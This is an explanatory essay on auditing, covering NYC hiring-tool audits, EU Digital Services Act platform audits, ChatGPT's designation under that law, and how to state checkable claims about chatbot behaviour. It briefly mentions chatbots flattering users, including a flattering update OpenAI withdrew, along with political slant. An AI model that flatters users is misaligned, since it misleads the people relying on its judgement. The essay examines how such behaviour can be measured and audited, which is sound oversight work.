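The best-known version of this argument comes from Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics. In the 1980s and 1990s, British governments extended auditing from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. In *The Audit Society* (1999, first published in 1997), Power traced this growth to political demands for accountability and argued that people expected more from audits than auditors could deliver.

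The quality of teaching or nursing is hard to measure, so an auditor who has to report on it will tend to check something easier, such as whether a hospital has a system for controlling quality and whether its files show that staff follow it. Power called this the "control of control".

Political slant in a chatbot is also hard to measure. Suppose a company's policy requires a slant test before every release. An auditor finds signed test forms for the last 12 releases and reports that the company follows its policy. If the test is ten easy questions, that report could be true even if the chatbot is badly slanted. Audits under the DSA also involve much procedural checking.

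Power also argued that audits change the organisations they examine, often for the worse. Some organisations set up an office to produce files for the auditors while everyone else carries on as before. In others, staff begin to shape their work around the files and neglect whatever the files do not record. When an audit misses a scandal, people usually respond by demanding more auditing, as happened with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the Enron scandal.

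The argument is hard to test, so it is more a warning than a finding. A year without scandals could mean that audits work or that nobody looked closely. In *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?*, Power (2022) gave a self-critical account of how he arrived at the thesis. Checking controls can also reveal a real fault, such as OpenAI's lack of a launch test for sycophancy.

### What readers take a clean report to mean

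Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what an audit opinion means and what readers think it means. A clean opinion covers only whether the accounts follow the rules, but many readers take it to mean that the company is honest, well run and likely to survive. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed soon after receiving a clean opinion, but its accounts may still have followed the rules.

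In 1993 Brenda Porter, an accounting researcher in New Zealand, divided the gap into three parts. Some readers expect things no auditor could reasonably do, some auditing standards require too little, and some auditors fail to do what the standards require. Clearer wording in the audit report helps only with the unreasonable expectations.

AI audits could have all three problems. A company whose auditor had spent three weeks looking for one danger could advertise its system as "independently audited", and few customers would ask what the audit had covered.

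Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu called this kind of problem "audit washing" in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), a paper for the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank. They warned that a poorly defined audit could make a harmful or even illegal system look acceptable. They did not oppose audits, but wanted rules to specify who conducts them, what they cover, and which methods and standards they use.

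### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City has run the best-documented test of compulsory AI audits. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that scores or selects job applicants. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor check it every year for racial and sex bias. They must also post a summary of the results online and tell applicants that they use the software. Although the law concerns hiring, an audit law for chatbots might well share some of its features, including public summaries and auditors paid by the companies.

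The auditor's main task is to calculate "impact ratios". If the software selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the ratio for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. As a rule of thumb, American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software without breaking this law, although it might be breaking others.

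According to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), news outlets told readers that employers would have to prove their software "isn't sexist or racist". A gap between what people expected of audits and what audits provide had therefore opened before most people could have read one.

Few employers published an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 with audit reports and 13 with notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

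The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides whether this describes its own hiring, so two employers could use the same product and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether one was required.

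The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, and did not reply to the researchers' inquiry.

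Employers have a motive not to publish their audit results. A low ratio on a public website is evidence for anyone who wants to sue for discrimination. *Null Compliance* puts the highest fine for not publishing at $547,500 a year, but a successful lawsuit could cost much more.

Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 44 reports containing 116 audits. Their results are less favourable to the sceptics in one respect, because employers were publishing some unflattering numbers. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier count, since each audit contains many ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53%.

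The quality of the audits was a bigger problem. Auditors may use invented "test data" when there are too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports did so. At least one auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so those scores did not measure how the software treats anyone. Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same product, so an employer can post an audit with little or no information about its own applicants.

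Missing data on applicants' race or sex could also change the results. Suppose the software selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and rejects another 20 people whose sex is unknown. If all 20 were women, the true rate for women would be 45 out of 120, and the ratio would be 0.75. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Where the number of such applicants was available, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 if all of them belonged to the group in question. That is an extreme assumption, and under a milder one the figure was 28%.

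Some companies still drew confident conclusions. One software vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". One auditor passed tools even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool on anything.

The rules are partly to blame. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that they leave auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors were inconsistent even on the impact ratio, which looks precise. It should never exceed 1, because each group's rate is divided by the highest group's rate, yet 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1 because auditors disagreed about which groups to include in the comparison. They would have much more room to disagree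 about how to measure flattery.

### The regulator's own audit

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mostly on complaints to enforce the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, an elected official whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement and called that enforcement "ineffective".

The state comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline with questions and complaints about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer. The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations,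 some involving the auditor's independence or the data. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department agreed to carry out ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. Both write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. The department promised to handle complaints better and examine audits more carefully. Citing limited resources, it declined to search for violations that nobody had complained about, or to investigate all the possible violations the comptroller had found. It also said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But the department relies on complaints, and its hotline loses most of them, so it would be unlikely to have such evidence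 even if non-compliance were widespread.

### Audits without an outside auditor

New York at least required employers to hire someone from outside, but much of what researchers call AI auditing involves no outsider. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents and closely analysed 58 about audits that look beyond the model to its connections with other software, its users and its surroundings. Such audits are relevant to influence, which also depends on more than the model. Most of the 58 involved no external, independent auditor. Nearly 75% used an internal approach, fewer than half used the word "auditor", and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification.

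Davis and colleagues compared AI auditing with aviation, where outside auditors follow set standards and test the whole system. They concluded that the AI work looks more like evaluation than formal audit. Internal staff often did this work because only they had access to the data and the model.

The review shows how loosely people use the word "audit", which makes it easier for a company to describe its own tests as one. It does not show that most AI audits of every kind are internal, because about two-thirds of the documents proposed a method instead of applying an existing one, and the searches ended in November 2024. Only about 5% of the documents concerned news or social media, while about a third concerned healthcare.

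### Audits that change conduct

Defenders of auditing can accept most of this evidence. Financial audits also miss frauds, and their readers misunderstand them, but on balance research on company accounts suggests that audits make those accounts more accurate. An audit can be worth having even if it catches only some wrongdoing, because people who expect to be audited may behave better.

In a study published in 2007, the economist Benjamin Olken tested the effect of audits in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. A village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit, but Olken arranged for some villages to be told beforehand that they would definitely be audited. He had engineers estimate what each finished road should have cost, and found that the promise of an audit reduced the share of spending that went missing by about eight percentage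 points. The auditors worked for the government, and officials could face embarrassment at a public village meeting or even prosecution. A chatbot company may have less to fear from an audit firm that it hires and pays itself.

The disagreement is therefore more about which audits work than about whether any can. Raji and colleagues concluded from audits in other fields that audits alone are unlikely to make AI companies accountable, and that their effect depends on the design of the institutions around them. Outsiders can look for several signs that an audit system does more than reassure.

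One sign that audits are informative is that auditors sometimes reach negative conclusions. If one in five chatbots fails a standard and an auditor's tests catch every failure, the chance that 20 randomly chosen chatbots would all pass is about 1%. A long run of clean reports should therefore make readers suspicious, although it can have an innocent explanation. American listed companies rarely publish accounts with an adverse opinion, partly because the SEC will not normally accept such accounts, so companies correct the errors their auditors find before the auditors sign.

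It matters whether companies correct the faults that auditors find. An auditor of AI systems could publish how many serious faults it found, how many the company fixed and whether the auditor repeated the failed tests afterwards. New York's law requires no corrections, and most readers could not detect one anyway, because the reports often don't identify the version of the software. *Null Compliance* reports that one employer said it had stopped using such software for jobs in the city to comply with the law. That would be a change in conduct, but the software may be just as biased elsewhere.

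The comptroller has followed up on audits of other bodies. In August 2026, City & State (2026) reported that a follow-up to a 2023 audit of city agencies' own use of AI found that the city had only partly carried out the earlier recommendations. An auditor who follows up can at least report that little has changed, even without the power to force a change.

The last sign is that someone with the power to act uses the reports. New York's lawmakers relied heavily on job applicants to read the audits and avoid biased employers. The students often gave up after clicking through an average of 17 to 19 web pages, and an applicant who found a bad result had no general right to a different selection process. Lawyers and federal regulators could do much more with a bad result, so employers had a reason to keep it from them.

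Stronger consequences can make an audit system less informative if companies still choose which reports to release. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the regulator, which would publish them all in one place. Employers could then no longer quietly withdraw a bad report, but they could still decide that the law does not apply to them.

California's Adam's Law partly follows this advice, because the attorney general will receive a summary of every required audit, though not normally the full report. If the first summaries, due in early 2029, are all favourable and nobody asks for the full reports, the sceptics will have a strong case. A few unfavourable summaries, followed by changes to the chatbots that a second auditor could confirm, would be good evidence against the sceptics' view.

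## What Europe's audits of large platforms have shown

The EU's DSA requires audits on a much larger scale than New York's hiring law does. It covers services that influence hundreds of millions of people, including Facebook, TikTok, YouTube, X and Google Search. Most of the auditors are large accounting firms working under ISAE 3000. The first reports appeared in late 2024, so there is now some evidence of how accountants audit recommendation feeds.

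### What the law requires

The European Commission designates platforms and search engines as "very large" if they have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Article 37 of the DSA requires each company that runs one to hire an independent organisation, at least once a year, to audit its compliance with the DSA and with any codes of conduct it has signed. Many of the duties are narrow, such as giving national authorities a contact address, but Articles 34 and 35 are much broader. They require a company to assess the "systemic risks" of its service, including risks to elections, children and users' mental well-being, and to take effective measures against them. A feed that favoured one side in an election would mainly fall under these two articles.

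The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the detailed rules. Auditors must reach reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels in ISAE 3000. For each duty, they conclude "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The comments can suggest better controls or a different benchmark, but must not concern compliance itself.

The company must give the auditor access to data, staff, premises and test environments, and must not influence the choice of methods. Under the regulation, auditors can reproduce a company's accuracy figures, run its systems in simulated environments, collect data from the live service or try to make it fail. The regulation also covers chat functions built on large language models, for which auditors should examine the company's own controls before choosing their tests. However, tests of algorithms are compulsory only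 where other work leaves the auditor with "reasonable doubts", as the legal commentator Daniel Holznagel points out in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*.

Companies must publish the audit report within three months after the audit ends, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, though they can redact sensitive information. If a conclusion is not positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the company publishes a second report on how it responded. This reporting is far more open than the company-written summaries under California's Adam's Law.

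The information in the reports is still old by the time the public can read it. The accounting firm EY finished Google's second audit, which covered June 2024 to May 2025, on 27 August 2025. Companies published that year's reports in late November and early December, so readers were learning about events six to 18 months old.

### Three rounds of reports

The first round covered 19 services. Three of the "Big Four" accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the audits, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. X chose FTI Consulting, which is not one of the Big Four. In the second round, only X and AliExpress, a Chinese online marketplace, changed auditors.

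KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counted the conclusions on individual duties in both rounds:

| Conclusion | 2024 (19 services) | 2025 (23 services) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

KPMG is a DSA auditor, so it was counting its own conclusions along with its competitors'. It has an interest in describing the trend as a "steady improvement", though anyone can check the count against the published reports. The percentages add up to 100 without a category for duties on which auditors reached no conclusion, so KPMG seems to have left those duties out. This probably makes the results look better, because the Commission suspected companies of breaching many of them.

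The overall opinions look much worse, because one negative conclusion is enough to make the whole opinion negative. In 2025, auditors gave 19 of the 23 services a negative overall opinion, about the same proportion as in 2024. If an auditor reached 50 conclusions about each service and each conclusion had a 6% chance of being negative, only about 5% of services would avoid a negative overall opinion. Readers therefore learn very little from a negative overall opinion, since it could result from one late notification or a serious failure to protect children.

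These auditors were at least willing to give their clients negative conclusions, but most of those had little to do with influence. The worst result in 2025 was on the duty to tell people promptly what a platform had decided about content they reported and how to challenge the decision. Auditors gave 43% of platforms a negative conclusion on that duty. They gave none on the rules for recommendation feeds, which require companies to explain the main factors behind a feed and offer one that does not use profiling. A year earlier, between 13% and 25% of conclusions on those rules were negative, depending on the rule.

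The broad duty to assess systemic risks produced the vaguest results. In 2025, auditors' conclusions were positive in 32% of cases, positive with comments in 45% and negative in 5%. In the other 18%, the auditors could not reach a conclusion.

The improvement between rounds could reflect better conduct, better paperwork or more lenient auditors, and the percentages don't show which. Small choices in how conclusions are counted also affect the results. Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in 2024 but the highest share of them in 2025. Its auditor had given one opinion for each article of the law, and KPMG applied that opinion to every duty within the article, which may have exaggerated the change.

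As of 1 December 2026, companies had not yet published all of the third-round reports, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), so it is too early to give shares like those for 2024 and 2025. FTI Consulting rated the pornography site Pornhub non-compliant on protecting children for the second year running. FTI rejected Pornhub's argument that checking every visitor's age would drive people to less safe sites.

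The third round is also the first to include the EU's code of conduct on disinformation, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. Most companies now compare their child protection measures with guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025. This gives auditors a benchmark that the company did not write, which they mostly lacked in the first round.

### The companies' own definitions

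The DSA contains many words that an auditor has to interpret. Platforms must handle complaints in a "timely" manner, for example, and suspend people who "frequently" post illegal content. In its Facebook audit report, EY copied the text of the law as the audit criteria and added "management's definition" where Meta had one. Meta defined "timely" as 72 hours and "frequently" as seven violations in a year, which led to a 24-hour block in the country concerned.

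EY's contract with Meta stated that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel found no place where EY had called one of Meta's definitions inadequate. The accounting firm BDO, which took over the audit of X in 2025, divided the work in the same way. BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* makes X responsible for interpreting the requirements and developing benchmarks. In the warehouse example, the wholesaler would decide how to value the chairs, and the auditor would check only that the wholesaler had followed its own method.

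This can hide a real problem. Campaign groups had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not preserve users' choice of a feed without profiling. EY did not mention the problem in its audit. According to Holznagel, this was because EY had never worked out whether the law requires the choice to last.

The auditors have a reasonable defence. Under the Commission's regulation, auditors should derive their criteria from the company's benchmarks, and should conclude "positive with comments" if the company meets those benchmarks but they have remarks about them. An auditor who thought 72 hours too slow could read this as an instruction to pass Facebook anyway. Holznagel replies that the DSA requires auditors to assess compliance with the law, and that a regulation made under it cannot reduce this to compliance with a company's reading of the law. He may be right, but the Commission shares the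 blame because it wrote the ambiguous rule.

Auditors could have done more even under this rule. The law requires terms and conditions to be in clear language. FTI applied published readability tests to X's terms and named the tests it used. Two auditors might choose different tests, but readers could see the disagreement and argue about it.

### Little testing, and a disclaimer on algorithms

Auditors reported some tests, but these were often very small. EY checked whether Facebook confirms receipt of reports of illegal content by inspecting one submission, and saw that a confirmation went out. Holznagel found no sign that auditors had sent large numbers of reports and timed the responses, or tried to get around a platform's safeguards.

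Auditors mostly examined platforms' procedures for handling systemic risks, which is close to what Michael Power called the "control of control". EY looked at how YouTube scored the probability and severity of each risk, but apparently did not estimate the risks itself. The DSA also requires a company to do an extra risk assessment before launching a feature that could have a critical impact. In the first round, auditors advised AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search to write clearer policies on when to do one but, as Albert points out, did not say whether any particular feature should have had one.

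In its report on YouTube, EY gave no opinion or assurance of any kind on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain similar statements. EY's reasons were that algorithms may not always work as intended and may reproduce their programmers' biases, but these seem to be reasons to test the algorithms.

A more charitable reading is that EY had examined the algorithms only as far as it thought the legal duties required, and did not want readers to think it had approved the whole recommendation system. That is honest, but it means the yearly audit of one of the world's most influential feeds gives the public no assurance about how the feed works.

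*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how auditors checked the same three rules on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. For each rule, it records the methods, evidence, admitted limitations and conclusions in the first-round reports.

| Rule | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can change how the feed selects posts | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Confirmed that the setting existed and was easy to reach | Could not tell whether the settings had worked all year |
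| No ads that use profiling for users known to be minors | Stated that YouTube identified minors with "reasonable accuracy", without figures | Accepted the age that users had given; Meta showed minors no ads | Gave no conclusion on the wider duty to protect minors |
| No ad targeting by sensitive data, such as health or politics | Found that advertisers could choose only from an approved list | Relied on a contract that made the data controller responsible | Tested whether the system blocked ads with banned keywords |

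None of the methods in the last row would detect indirect targeting. An advertiser who cannot select "people with diabetes" might still reach many of them by selecting a permitted interest, such as sugar-free recipes.

Solarova and colleagues also noticed that auditors who admitted they lacked evidence gave less favorable conclusions, while claims without supporting figures could receive positive ones. KPMG was right not to pass TikTok's settings if it could not get evidence about every change to the feed during the year. But a reader who compared only the conclusions might decide that TikTok was worse than YouTube, when TikTok's auditor may just have been stricter.

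The study covers only four reports, three of them by EY, and the confidential versions may describe more testing. Solarova and colleagues also themselves work on the remedy they propose, which is to test feeds with simulated users. But they cite a good example of why auditors should not rely on what a platform says about itself. In another team's research, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the explanation for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented.

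The Commission has shown that a closer examination is possible. According to advertising.gr's *Προειδοποίηση της Κομισιόν προς το TikTok για τις επιπτώσεις του αλγορίθμου του*, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed how its algorithm can lead users into "rabbit holes" of similar videos, for example about weight loss. It also found that the algorithm gave more weight to how long people watched than to their requests to see less of something. TikTok can contest these findings, but they concern how the feed affects its users, a subject on which KPMG had declined to give assurance.

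### Silence during investigations

In the first round of audits, EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties and KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's, because the European Commission was already investigating whether the platforms were meeting those duties. They included assessing and reducing systemic risks and protecting children.

The firms were following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. The group argues that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

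Auditors who need reasonable assurance should take contrary evidence seriously. But EY stated that Meta had cooperated fully, so EY could have gathered its own evidence even if the Commission already had some. It could then have reported what it found and warned readers that the Commission might have more evidence. Holznagel argues that nothing in Article 37 allows auditors to skip these duties.

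The gaps can also last a long time. KPMG's first audit of AliExpress reached no conclusion on the company's main duties concerning systemic risk. In July 2026, more than a year and a half after the first audit reports came out, the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit goods. An independent view would be especially useful to the public during an investigation like this.

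### X replaces its auditor

The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, but X's auditor, FTI Consulting, still reached conclusions on the duties under investigation. FTI was the only auditor in the first round to give negative conclusions on systemic risk.

FTI found that X had not properly examined how its recommendation system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected these risks. X said it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but could not produce the assessment. X also had a policy of leaving some borderline posts up while showing them to fewer people. FTI criticised X for counting this policy only as a way to reduce risk, although leaving the posts up could also create risk.

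X did not carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. It argued that the law was unclear, and that the Commission was still investigating and might eventually disagree with FTI. It then hired BDO for the second audit.

BDO counted 75 provisions in its audit of X and gave 51 of them a positive conclusion, with or without comments. It followed the industry guidance and gave no conclusion on the ten provisions under investigation. For the other 14, nothing had happened during the year to trigger the duty, so BDO checked only the design of X's procedures.

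BDO's overall opinion on X was "Negative (Qualified)", but BDO explained that it would have been "positive with comments" without the ten missing conclusions. Under the rules BDO quoted, a negative opinion requires at least one negative conclusion, and X had none. EY faced the same problem with Facebook and Instagram and gave no overall opinion. Readers could easily conclude that X had done worse than Facebook, although both outcomes resulted from the Commission's investigations.

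X's motive for changing auditors is uncertain. Doing so is legal, and some other EU audit rules require it periodically to protect independence. BDO's silence does not show that it was favouring X, since the coalition recommends the same caution for every client. But X could have predicted this silence when it hired BDO, and as a result nobody outside the company learned from the second audit whether X had fixed the faults FTI had found.

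In December 2025 the Commission fined X for breaking three rules, on deceptive design, its advertising archive and researchers' access to public data. All three were among the provisions on which BDO had given no conclusion. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) describes some of the Commission's evidence. X gave paying subscribers a blue "verified" tick, and its staff spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds reviewing each application. An auditor with a legal right to X's data could have asked for the same information.

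BDO also stated that its report was only for X, the Commission and the national regulator, and that nobody else should rely on it. This excludes X's users, even though X has to publish the report.

### What the audits did reveal

Without the audits, the public would probably not know that Facebook defined "timely" as within 72 hours. Researchers and regulators can now challenge that definition or compare it with another platform's.

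Some faults also became less common after auditors reported them. Between the first two rounds, negative conclusions fell from 36% to 14% on how platforms process reports of illegal content, and from 26% to 5% on the rule that platforms must explain why they removed or restricted something. The group of services had changed a little, and KPMG saw limited evidence that the corrections would last. But these duties are fairly easy to check, so better performance is a plausible explanation for the drop.

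In a case KPMG describes without naming the platform, an auditor gave a negative conclusion on manipulative design because of the platform's endless scrolling and time-limited offers. This shows that auditors can judge a feature by how it might influence people, although other auditors mostly recommended that companies document their policies better.

Pornhub's case shows that an audit alone can achieve little. Its auditor, FTI, failed it twice on protecting children, but Pornhub still refused to check every visitor's age. Only a regulator can force a change, and the European Commission has to make its own case before it can fine anyone. The Commission describes audits as one of several sources that regulators can use.

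### ChatGPT comes under the law

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, joining Google Search and Microsoft's Bing. According to Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, ChatGPT was the first AI assistant to be designated.

The DSA does not mention chatbots, so the Commission had to fit ChatGPT into an existing category. It called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can search the web. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU for its search function, more than three times the threshold for designation. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* said the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, such as Grok on X. The Commission can examine such a chatbot as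 part of the network, and it opened an investigation into Grok in January 2026.

OpenAI must meet its new duties by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It must assess and reduce risks, including those to elections, children and users' mental well-being, commission yearly audits, and give approved researchers access to data. ChatGPT began showing advertisements in Europe in August 2026, and PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) explains that OpenAI must now keep a public archive of them. The maximum fine for breaking these rules is 6% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover.

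Under the Commission's regulation, the first audited period starts four months after a company is notified of its designation, and the auditor must finish the report within a year of that start. If OpenAI received notice on 31 August 2026, the period begins at the end of December 2026 and the report is due a year later. The public might not see it until about the end of March 2028, which is still earlier than the deadline for the first audits under Adam's Law.

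It is less clear which parts of ChatGPT the audit will cover. The 159.1 million people who use its search function are only some of its European users, and many conversations involve no web search. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that the decision does not seem to separate ChatGPT's functions. They compare it with the designation of Snapchat, which covered its social network but not its private messages. If ChatGPT were treated the same way, an audit might cover search answers but leave out ordinary chats.

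However, Article 34 also requires companies to assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could qualify as one. They argue that even if it does not, OpenAI would have to consider how the design of the underlying model affects the information people receive. PPC Land reports that the Commission's new investigative powers also cover related systems where applicable.

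Whether an audit covers all of ChatGPT or only its search feature matters most for flattery and emotional dependence. A user who asks whether to leave a spouse, or who shares a bad business plan, may never trigger a web search. If the audit covered only search, a flattering update like the one OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 could fall largely outside it. Political slant and hidden advertising would be easier to include, because they can affect which sources ChatGPT cites and which products it recommends when it searches.

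Even an audit of the whole service might not measure any of these directly. If the auditor worked as EY did at Facebook, OpenAI would decide how much flattery counts as a risk, and the auditor would check whether OpenAI had followed its own procedure for limiting it. If the Commission opened an investigation into the chat function before the end of 2027, an auditor who followed the industry's guidance would probably give no conclusion on it.

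## Can a claim about an AI system's behaviour be stated so that it can be checked?

EY could not test whether Facebook handled complaints in a "timely" manner until Meta defined the word as 72 hours. Most companies' statements about their chatbots use terms that have no such definition. If a company promises that its chatbot respects users' wellbeing, an auditor with access to every file would still not know what evidence could prove the promise false.

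*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood of being true people can assess with evidence and arguments. Its examples of claims by AI developers range from following their own rules on data use to acting in line with society's interests. An auditor could check the claim about data use by comparing the rules with records of who opened which files, but it is hard to imagine what would disprove the claim about society's interests.

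### What auditors test in a set of accounts

Accountants had to solve a similar problem. To check a statement that a warehouse held 10,000 chairs worth £500,000 on 31 December, auditors split it into several smaller claims, which they call assertions, and test each one separately.

Existence means the recorded chairs are real. The auditor picks lines from the stock record and looks for the chairs. Completeness means the record leaves nothing out, so the auditor picks chairs in the warehouse and looks for them in the record. Accuracy means the quantities and prices are right. Cut-off means events fall in the correct period, so chairs that arrived on 2 January do not count.

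Suppose a company states that its chatbot flattered users in 0.5% of conversations last quarter. The figure is wrong if the company counted conversations that contained no flattery (existence), missed some that did (completeness), miscalculated (accuracy), or included some from a different quarter (cut-off). Completeness deserves the most suspicion, because the company gains from undercounting. An auditor who reviewed only the conversations that the company had flagged as flattering would learn nothing about the ones it missed.

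### The parts of a checkable claim

These possible errors suggest what a claim about behaviour has to specify. The example in the table is invented.

| Part | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | The model and the settings around it | Version X of the consumer app, with memory switched on |
| Population | The conversations that the claim covers | English text chats in which adults ask for an opinion of their own work, plans or conduct |
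| Behaviour | What counts as a failure | Praise or agreement that nothing in the chat supports |
| Measurement | Who judges, and how | Two trained graders with a published guide, and a third to settle disagreements |
| Threshold | How much is too much | 1% of these chats |
| Confidence | How strong the evidence must be | 95% |
| Period | When the chats took place | 1 January to 31 March 2027 |
| Exclusions | What the claim leaves out | Users who have opted out of research |

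A claim about an AI system's behaviour should include the test settings because they can change the result. In guidance on outside evaluations in May 2026, OpenAI said that performance depends on the tools and software around a model as well as on the model. It also said reports should specify which claim a test was meant to support.

A claim about an AI system can easily cover more situations than were tested. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported Anthropic's warning that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. A company that has tested only single questions should claim only that its chatbot answers single questions well.

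In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic asks researchers to state precisely what counts as a pass or a fail. It also asks them to measure two opposite failures: giving harmful answers and refusing to help when the chatbot should. Similarly, a test for flattery should also measure needless harshness, because a chatbot that was harsh about everything would score very well if the test counted only undeserved praise.

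Many existing tests would not support a claim as precise as the one in the table. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that a review of 445 AI evaluations found undefined concepts, weak measures and conclusions that went beyond the evidence. AI companies know about the problem. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than the one before, it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built.

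### Controls, behaviour and effects on people

A company can make claims about its controls, its chatbot's behaviour or the chatbot's effects on people. "We test every release for flattery, and a failure blocks the launch" is a claim about controls. An auditor can check it by reading launch records, asking staff who has the power to stop a release, and re-running some of the tests. If the company released 12 versions in a year, the auditor can look at all 12, so doesn't need statistics.

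To check a claim about behaviour, such as "Our chatbot flatters users in under 1% of these chats", an auditor needs a sample of the conversations and a reliable way to grade them. Good controls make good behaviour more likely but do not prove it. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, designed a method for examining both how an organisation built a system and what the system produced. They tried it on a tool that tags business documents and one that allocates housing assistance. They did not try to show that better processes cause better results, which they said would take long studies in many fields.

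"Our chatbot does not change how people vote" is a claim about effects. Nobody can verify it from transcripts alone, because a transcript does not show what the person would have done without the chatbot. The auditor has to compare users with similar people who used a different version or none, ideally after assigning them at random. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, gives an example from software development, a randomised trial of AI coding tools run by the research organisation METR. Contrary to expectations, developers took longer with the tools, which tests of the tools alone could not have revealed.

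Detecting small effects also requires very large trials. Suppose people's views on a 100-point political scale have a standard deviation of 25 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 5 points, researchers need about 390 people in each of two groups. Detecting a 1-point shift takes about 9,800 in each group, because a shift one-fifth the size requires 25 times as many people. The 9.4-point shift that Hackenburg and colleagues found came from models told to persuade. An ordinary chatbot with a slight slant would probably have a much smaller effect, which might also take months to build up while people were hearing about politics from many other sources.

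AI companies are better placed than academics to run such trials, since they already give different versions to randomly chosen users. OpenAI did this before its April 2025 update but compared only ratings and how people used the model. With users' consent, an auditor could add a few survey questions to such a trial and measure effects at much lower cost than researchers who have to recruit every participant.

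### Three vague claims, rewritten

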